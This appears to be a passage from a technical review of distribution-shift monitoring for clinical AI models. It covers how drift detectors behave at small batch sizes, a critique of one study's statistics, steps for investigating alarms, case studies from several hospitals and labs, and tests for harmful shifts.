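Singh tested the index and four other detectors on 30 simulated days without a change, using census records with 14 features, such as age. The simulation used five random seeds for every batch size from 50 to 500 in steps of 50. The other detectors were the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the maximum mean discrepancy, the least-squares density difference (which estimates the difference between two distributions directly) and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new inputs from reference inputs and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUROC reaches 0.6.

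The index used an alarm threshold of 0.2 and ten bins meant to hold equal numbers of inputs. The table compares its false alarms with those the chi-square approximation predicts, first for a single feature and then for a rule that raises an alarm if any of 14 independent features crosses the threshold.

| Batch size | Average index from noise alone | Predicted alarm days in 30, one feature | Predicted alarm days in 30, any of 14 features | Alarm days in Singh's test |
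|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 10.5 | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | less than 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.6 |

Small-sample bias, multiplied over 14 features, can explain the daily alarms at 50 inputs. It is far too small to explain the results at 100 and 150, most likely because some bins are sparse. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise at least five expected inputs in each bin, and preferably ten, for the approximation to hold. The logarithm exaggerates the effect of low counts. For example, a bin that should hold five of 50 inputs but gets only one adds 0.129 to the index, twice what the approximation gives.

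Empty bins are worse, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Programs often replace the zero with a tiny share such as 0.0001. An empty bin that should hold 3% of inputs then adds 0.17, and ordinary noise in the other bins will often push the total above 0.2. Potgieter and colleagues' version of the formula instead leaves out empty bins, so when a group disappears completely, its bin adds nothing to the total.

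Singh does not explain how the test handled empty bins or combined the 14 features, but some of the features are categorical and may be impossible to divide into ten equal bins. Suppose the 14 features had 30 bins in total that were each expected to hold 3% of the data. At least one bin would be empty on about 23 of 30 days with batches of 100, eight days with batches of 150 and two days with batches of 200. This is only an illustration, but the number of days falls with batch size in much the same way as Singh's counts.

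A hospital that wants to use the index on small batches should merge sparse bins and set the threshold by replaying normal days. Another option is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and stays defined when one of them has an empty bin. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's tests with two samples of 200 and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the divergence had a false-alarm rate of about 4.3%, compared with up to 6.1% for the index. However, it detected a real change only 27% of the time, compared with 32% for the index.

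### Checking the correction for multiple tests

Singh's paper also concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for the other three statistical detectors but made them somewhat less sensitive. Its tables support neither claim. The false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction for all three detectors at all ten batch sizes, and the table of detection rates includes only uncorrected results.

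The corrected threshold is also wrong. Dividing 0.05 by 14 features gives 0.0036, not the 0.007 in the paper. For the maximum mean discrepancy and the density difference, there was no reason to divide by 14, because each compares all the features in a single test.

Other details suggest that the tests did not run as described. At the 5% level, a single valid test should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 uncorrected tests should raise an alarm on about 15 days if the features are independent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged at most 0.4 false alarms. The software may have corrected for the number of features by default, which would also make the two sets of counts identical.

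The two kernel methods used only 100 permutations, so their p-values come in steps of about 0.01. Only the most extreme possible result falls below a threshold of 0.007. To limit a permutation test to one false alarm a year, a hospital needs a threshold near 0.0027 and therefore several thousand permutations.

The counts are too small to rank the better detectors. An average of 0.2 false alarms per run over five runs is one alarm in 150 simulated days, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 27 days to one every 16 years. The normal batches also came from the reference set, but this overlap reduces sampling noise by only about 3%, even for batches of 500 out of 30,000.

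### Detection delay against shift size

Singh's second experiment is closer to the plot a hospital needs. It used batches of 200 and gradually raised the ages in the data over ten days, until they were 5 to 20 years higher. Each table cell gives the share of shifted days with an alarm, followed by the average delay.

| Final rise in age | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Population stability index | Density difference | Adversarial validation |
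|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30%, 7.4 days | 40%, 5.2 days | 8%, 7.0 days | 0% |
| 10 years | 68%, 4.2 days | 66%, 3.6 days | 48%, 5.8 days | 0% |
| 15 years | 86%, 2.2 days | 74%, 3.2 days | 64%, 4.4 days | 28%, 8.2 days |
| 20 years | 90%, 2.0 days | 84%, 2.6 days | 74%, 3.6 days | 46%, 6.4 days |

For the smallest shift, the density difference raised an alarm on only 8% of shifted days, and the variation between runs implies that it missed the shift completely in some of them. Its average delay of 7.0 days must come only from the runs in which it detected the shift, so it is weak evidence that the density difference is faster than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which averaged 7.4 days.

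The stability index appears to detect the two smaller shifts fastest, but it also raised an average of 1.6 false alarms in 30 normal days, compared with 0.2 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in the same experiment. Some of its early detections may be false alarms that happened to fall after the shift began. Raising its threshold until their false alarm rates matched would show whether it has any real advantage.

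The maximum mean discrepancy is missing from the table because it detected nothing, even when ages rose by 20 years, although its false-alarm rate was among the lowest in the study. The shift affected only one of 14 features, and Singh suggests that the default kernel settings made the test insensitive to such a change. Zamzmi and colleagues saw a similar failure in their CT task, where features from an autoencoder passed 98.9% of normal slices but caught only 1.4% of unusual ones. Both methods would have looked excellent in a test that only replayed normal days, but injecting a few unusual inputs would have revealed the problem immediately.

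## Investigating an alarm

An alarm indicates that the average score has moved further than it usually does on normal days. Finding the cause takes other evidence. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because a faulty database join fails to match some customers with their listening records and fills in zeros. The recorded data can look the same in both cases, but the first may call for retraining the model and the second for repairing the join.

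A sensible order starts with the cheapest checks, which are also the ones that could make the later checks misleading:

1. Count the day's inputs and look for missing data.
2. Look for changes to the model, the preprocessing or the code that calculates the score.
3. Find out whether a few extreme inputs moved the mean or most scores did.
4. Break the mean down by site, device, weekday and patient group.
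5. See whether fresh days confirm the change.

If the shift is large enough to put patients at risk, staff should stop relying on the model while they work through the list.

### Missing data and software changes

Suppose 60 images arrive on a day when the hospital expects 100, and the missing 40 are from an outpatient clinic whose file transfer failed. The remaining images come from a sicker group of patients than usual, so the mean score may rise even though the hospital's patients have not changed. Staff should compare each site's count with its usual count for that weekday, look for duplicates, and recalculate the mean once any late images have arrived.

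Missing data can go unnoticed when old values are used in place of new ones. *A global log for medical AI* describes BEACON, a system that predicts organ failure in intensive care in Bern, Switzerland. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest laboratory result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The first check for a model that uses patient records should therefore cover how old the values are as well as how many are missing.

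The second check compares the start of the shift with a dated list of software changes. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists preprocessing code, feature definitions, data interfaces and software dependencies among the things that can change a system's output while the trained model stays the same. A CUSUM chart gives only a rough estimate of when a shift began, so software changes shortly before or after the estimated date are also possible causes.

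A faster test is to rescore a fixed set of stored inputs. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson et al., 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic laboratory that uses a neural network to look for leukaemia cells left after treatment. At the start of each shift, the user runs a prepared test file, and the software compares a digital fingerprint of the output with the one recorded during validation. A hospital could do the same with 50 stored X-rays. If their scores have changed by more than rounding error, the software has changed. Otherwise, the cause is probably earlier, in the patients, the scanners or the file transfer. The files should be stored as the scanner produced them, so that the test includes the preprocessing.

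### Extreme inputs or a general shift

Suppose the mean of 100 scores is 0.5 instead of 0. If five images score 10 and the rest are normal, removing those five brings the mean back to about 0. If every score has risen by 0.5, removing the top five lowers the mean only to about 0.39. Comparing the median with its usual value also distinguishes these two cases. Someone should then look at the highest-scoring images, because a knee X-ray or a badly cropped image is usually obvious.

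The Mayo laboratory's records show how isolated outliers differ from a general shift. Its monitor compresses each sample's data, reconstructs them and measures the error, which is large for samples unlike the training data. Between May and November 2024, 26 of 874 samples fell outside limits set at three standard deviations. Seheult and colleagues traced 17 of them to patients with far more leukaemia cells than most of the training patients, and the remaining nine to other blood cancers or unusual cell markers. There was no sign that the laboratory's intake as a whole had changed.

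The laboratory declares drift only if at least five samples on one day fall outside the limits in the same direction. This never happened, but that is weak evidence of stability. The laboratory analysed about seven samples per working day, so even if half of all samples had begun to exceed the upper limit, the chance of an alarm on a given day would have been only 23%. A chart of the average error would have been much more sensitive to a small general shift.

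### Breaking the mean down by group

If most scores seem to have moved, the next possibility is a change in case mix, the proportions of different kinds of patient. This table uses invented numbers to compare a normal week of 700 X-rays with a week when outpatient clinics ran a reduced service.

| Patient group | Images, normal week | Images, alarm week | Mean score, normal week | Mean score, alarm week |
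|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 420 | 210 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Ward patients | 210 | 350 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Intensive care | 70 | 140 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All | 700 | 700 | 0 | 0.34 |

The overall mean rises by 0.34, which is more than six standard deviations of a weekly mean in the running example, yet no group's mean has changed. In general, the change in the overall mean splits into two parts:

change = Σ (new share − old share) × old group mean + Σ new share × (new group mean − old group mean).

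The first sum is the effect of case mix. Here it is 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.34, and the second sum is zero. If a scanner fault had raised every score by 0.34 instead, the first sum would be zero and the second would be 0.34.

A change in case mix is a real shift, and it can lower a model's overall accuracy even if the model performs as well as before on each patient group. For example, if the model is right for 95% of outpatients, 90% of ward patients and 80% of intensive-care patients, the change lowers its overall accuracy from 92% to 89.5%. Repairing the scanner or the software would not help in this case.

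How often case mix explains an alarm depends on the setting. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* examined deaths after heart bypass surgery in New York State. Adjusting for patients' risk changed few of the signals in charts over time, but adjusted and unadjusted comparisons between hospitals agreed only moderately. *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations* added an adjustment for season and long-term trend to charts that already allowed for case mix. The original charts gave 51 signals and the adjusted ones 48, but only 40 were the same. We cannot tell which version was better without knowing which signals were real. The disagreement is still a good reason to compare an alarm week with the same season in an earlier year, if the hospital has the data.

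Breaking the data down into groups also creates more chances for false alarms. If staff examine 20 independent groups and treat any deviation of more than two standard deviations as a finding, they have a 61% chance of at least one finding even when nothing has changed. Staff should treat a suspicious group as a hypothesis to test on data from later days.

### Confirming the change on fresh days

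The daily means that raised the alarm overstate the size of the shift, because only extreme means raise an alarm. Each daily mean is the true mean plus noise, so when the shift is small, the mean crosses the limit only on days when the noise pushes it in the same direction as the shift. The table gives the average result for the running example, with 100 images a day and limits at ±0.42.

| True shift | Average deviation on days above the upper limit |
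|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 |

On the day of an alarm, a true shift of 0.2 looks more than twice as large as it is, and a false alarm shows a deviation of almost the same size. Staff can therefore learn very little from the size of the deviation that day about whether a modest shift is real.

CUSUM alarms have the same bias. If the upper sum has been above zero for N days and has just passed h, the average z over those days must exceed k + h/N. With k = 0.5, h = 4.77 and N = 10, the average must exceed 0.98 standard deviations, even if the alarm is false.

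Data from days after the alarm do not have this bias if staff decide in advance how many days to use. The mean of the next seven days has a standard deviation of 0.053 if the days are independent. Because this is a single test of a specific suspicion, a limit at two standard deviations is strict enough. It would confirm a false alarm 2.3% of the time and a true shift of 0.2 about 96% of the time.

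*A global log for medical AI* reports a brief alarm in BEACON's records. It came from a CUSUM chart of the gap in AUROC between male and female patients over successive 18-day periods. In early February 2026 the sum reached 0.231, just above its threshold of 0.225, and then fell. The researchers attributed the spike to small numbers of patients in some periods. The baseline is another likely cause, since they had estimated its mean and standard deviation from only two periods.

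### How Clalit traced a changed blood test

Clalit Health Services uses a model's predictions of hospital admission risk to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. Its monitoring system caught a slow drift in blood-enzyme results because it tracked each of the model's inputs individually. Investigators traced the mid-2023 alarm to a new test kit that all of Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March, then measured the effect on the model's predictions.

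To estimate the effect, the team ran the model on past data every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, once with the drifted values and once with corrected ones. After 18 months, the predicted risk differed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. For most patients the effect was too small to matter, but it could have changed the order of a few patients near the cut-off for a nurse's call. This kind of comparison is useful because it requires no outcome data, but it cannot show whether the predictions became less accurate.

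A single OOD score might have missed this shift. For 48 uncorrelated, normally distributed inputs, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 48, with a standard deviation of 9.8. If one input rises by one standard deviation in every patient, the average distance rises by 1, or about 0.1 standard deviations of the score. If sampling noise is the only source of variation, a batch would need roughly 1,800 patients for a 90% chance of an alarm, but only 18 if that input were charted on its own. Hospitals whose models use tables of measurements should therefore chart the individual inputs too, even if staff consult those charts only after an alarm.

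### FAMOS and the lost monitoring data

A test of the monitoring service FAMOS at two large NHS trusts shows what happens when an investigation starts too late. Luis and colleagues, who described the service in September 2026, simulated routine use by running two commercial X-ray programs on stored images, 898 from the first trust and 564 from the second. Results reached a dashboard about 20 seconds after each image entered the system.

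The input monitor reduced each image's features to 27 numbers and calculated their squared Mahalanobis distance from the average. It flagged 78 of the first trust's 898 images. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems. They give causes for 66 images, some with more than one: poor positioning in 43, implants or medical devices in 16 and artefacts in 12. They do not account for the other 12 flagged images.

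The team set the threshold by resampling the images 1,000 times, taking the 90th percentile of the distances each time, and choosing a value near the top of those 1,000 results. This method flags a little under 10% of almost any collection, so the number flagged here (78 of 898, or 8.7%) is not evidence that the images were unusual. The causes of the flags are more informative, since a technician can correct poor positioning. But the team had deliberately included images with artefacts, and the article gives no rate of quality problems among unflagged images for comparison.

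The second monitor was the CUSUM chart of each program's reported findings, adjusted for age and sex. The expected probability of each finding came from a regression fitted to baseline images.

Most findings remained stable. The first program began to report one kind of lung opacity more often and two changes in the aorta less often, and the second began to report masses in the middle of the chest more often. Some or all of these four alarms may be due to chance. Each chart had about a 5% probability of a false alarm, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts. At that rate, forty findings across the two programs, each tested in both directions, would produce four false alarms on average.

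All these results come from the first trust. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team extracted the second trust's data later than that, so the team could not analyse that trust's inputs or program outputs. Luis and colleagues recommend keeping the data longer and extracting it automatically.

Keeping images for only 30 days is not enough to investigate small shifts. In the running example, CUSUM takes 69 days on average to detect a shift of 0.05, and by then every image from before the shift would usually have been deleted. Clalit's investigators also had to look back about three months.

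For each input, a hospital should log:

- the time, site, device and a coded patient number
- the versions of the model, preprocessing and score code
- the score, the feature vector and the model's output
- any missing or substituted values, and a reference to the original image.

A vector of 512 features takes about 2 kilobytes, so storing one per image at 100 images a day takes about 75 megabytes a year. Privacy is a more serious constraint than storage. *A global log for medical AI* proposes a standard record for each use of a medical model, with references in place of raw images where possible and long-term summaries after detailed records expire. The software creates the record when the model starts, so a record exists even if the run fails. *A global log for medical AI* also allows hospitals to log only high-risk cases, but warns that this may bias the records. Logging only those cases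 would be a mistake for drift monitoring, because investigators need ordinary inputs from before the alarm for comparison.

### Changed inputs and worse predictions

After confirming a shift in the inputs, staff still need to know whether the model has become less accurate. Kore and colleagues found that the inputs shifted clearly when COVID-19 arrived but the model's AUROC stayed stable, and the same happens outside medicine. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of general-purpose models for tabular data, includes four datasets on hospital readmissions, bank marketing, credit defaults and the US census. On these datasets, five common detectors separated the new data from the old with an AUROC of at least 0.9, but accuracy did not fall by more than 4.84 percentage points. The researchers could not establish a smaller fall than that with 1,280 examples, so smaller losses remain possible.

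Estimating the new accuracy without labels requires an assumption about the cause of the shift, as Leest and colleagues demonstrated with the subscription model. One standard method, importance weighting, gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new inputs. Another, optimal transport, matches new inputs to old cases and assumes that the right answers have stayed the same. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score and the error from assuming that performance had not changed.

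| Cause of the shift | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join writes zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for one cause and is worse than doing nothing for the other. Importance weighting fails after the faulty join because it treats active customers who have false zeros as if they were the inactive customers in the old data. These results are good evidence for finding the cause before estimating the harm, although they come from one dataset with simulated faults.

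### Tests for harmful shifts

Some tests raise an alarm only if the model's errors increase. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use correct labels for at least some of the new inputs, which may arrive late. The user chooses a measure of error and a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The test raises an alarm when

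lower bound on the new error rate > upper bound on the old error rate + tolerance.

The test is anytime-valid, and an alarm counts as false if the true increase has never exceeded the tolerance. Its guarantee requires independent observations and an error measure with a fixed maximum, but it holds under any kind of shift, including a change in which answers are correct.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits and set a tolerance of ten points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently raise an alarm, but moving them within the frame did, even though a person would hardly notice. How strange an image looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how harmful the shift is.

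Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the method to work without new labels. They train a second model on old labelled data to predict the first model's errors. They choose a threshold on the predicted error that separates inputs with large errors from those with small ones, and monitor the share of new inputs above it. The second model can be quite inaccurate, as long as it ranks difficult inputs above easy ones.

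The guarantee against false alarms assumes that inputs that look difficult but that the model handles well have not become more common than they were in the old data. A new scanner could violate this assumption by producing images that look odd but are easy to diagnose. Even if the assumption holds, the test can miss harm. For example, if a new guideline changes the right diagnosis for familiar-looking images, the test can miss the resulting errors because the second model's predictions stay the same.

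Across many artificial shifts in four datasets, the test detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. On census data from different states and years, the test had only 2% false alarms but detected just 48% of harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model is still accurate.

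*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few correct labels with many labels from another model. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = (error on new inputs, using the other model's labels) + (true error − error using the other model's labels, both on the correctly labelled sample).

Suppose the error rate is 12% on 1,000 X-rays labelled by the other model. On 100 X-rays that a radiologist has also labelled, the error rate is 15% by the radiologist's labels and 11% by the other model's. The corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. This estimate is unbiased even if the other model is inaccurate, as long as the radiologist's 100 images are a random sample of the new ones rather than cases that someone found suspicious.

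The experiments used one correct label for every 15 unlabelled inputs. When noise gradually degraded a stream of photographs, the true error rate passed the tolerance at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for correct labels alone. A label-free test (not the one by Amoukou and colleagues) raised no alarm during the experiment. For a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the tolerance at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and correct labels alone did so at about step 530. The combined method therefore shortened the delay by 12–20%, which is useful but modest. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital.

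When conditions change over time, all three tests track the average error since monitoring began, so a long normal period can hide new harm. Suppose a model performs normally for 300 days and its error rate then rises by 20 percentage points. If the tolerance is five points, the average takes 100 more days to reach it, however many labels are available. A hospital should therefore start a new test when an input alarm occurs.

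### Should harmless shifts count?

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that monitors should ignore shifts that do not harm performance, because unnecessary alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run. They contrast their approach with that of Vovk and colleagues, who propose retraining once the data no longer look like independent draws from one fixed distribution. A less drastic option than retraining is to re-evaluate the model after any confirmed input shift.

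The case for ignoring harmless shifts is strongest when labels are quick and cheap to get, because staff can then measure harm directly. Radiology labels are often slow or expensive. An average error rate can also hide a serious drop in performance for one disease or patient group, and the evidence that justified using the model came from a population that has since changed.

A hospital does better to re-evaluate the model after every confirmed shift, provided it keeps the evaluation small and retrains only when there is evidence of harm. About 250 labelled images give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false result. At two minutes per image, a radiologist could label them in roughly a day. That is too much work for every daily alarm but reasonable for the few shifts that pass the earlier checks.

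### Deciding what to do

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that recent tests for harmful shifts don't include a procedure for responding when a shift is detected. The hospital has to develop its own, preferably before the first alarm.

If the checks find no cause and the following days look normal, recording the alarm is enough. Several unexplained alarms in the same direction may later turn out to reflect a slow drift.

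If the cause is a fault, staff should repair it and rescore the stored inputs from the affected days. The mean score for those days should then return to normal. Clinicians may also need to review predictions that the model made during the fault. When there are several faults, the one that causes the largest shift is not necessarily the most urgent. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of columns may have little effect, while a short delay in updating one important input may do real damage.

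If the population has changed, the next step is to label a random sample of recent images. When a disease appears in only 5% of images, a sample of 250 contains about 12 cases, too few to measure how many the model misses. Staff can label extra images from the groups that changed, or extra images that the model classified as positive, and then weight the results to match the true proportions.

The people providing labels should not see the model's answers. At the second FAMOS trust, the modelled rate at which readers accepted the program's output rose from about 71% to 83% over ten sessions. The study did not have the correct diagnoses, so it could not show whether readers were learning when to trust the program or deferring to it. If they were deferring, their labels would make a failing model look accurate.

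Routine labelling provides a baseline from before the shift. Experts at the Mayo laboratory re-examine 14 randomly chosen negative cases each month. In the first six months they found one error in 84 cases, which gave the laboratory 95% confidence that at least 95% of its negative results were correct.

If the sample shows that the model has become worse, the hospital can restrict it to the patients or scanners for which it still works while someone prepares a new version. *Artificial Intelligence in Photodynamic Therapy* warns against retraining automatically after drift, because an update may correct one error but make results worse for another group. It recommends testing the new version in the background, validating it again and deciding in advance when to return to the old one. For commercial products, the hospital usually has to involve the manufacturer. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*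 describes the FDA's predetermined change control plans, which specify in advance the changes a manufacturer may make and how it will verify them.

A new baseline is justified when the change is lasting, its cause is known and the model performs acceptably on the new inputs. HFMA's *The SPC advantage*, an article for NHS finance staff, gives similar advice for control charts and suggests waiting for perhaps 12 points after the change. Twelve daily means are enough to show that a shift has lasted but too few to set new limits, because a centre line estimated from them would typically be off by 0.29 standard deviations. An error of that size would shorten the CUSUM chart's average time between false alarms from 370 days to about 100.

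A hospital can move the centre line provisionally, keep the old estimate of day-to-day spread, and recalculate both after about 60 days. It should not reset the baseline while a fault continues or just to stop repeated alarms, because the fault would then become part of the baseline. If only the case mix has changed, the hospital can calculate a new expected mean immediately by weighting the old group baselines by the new proportions.
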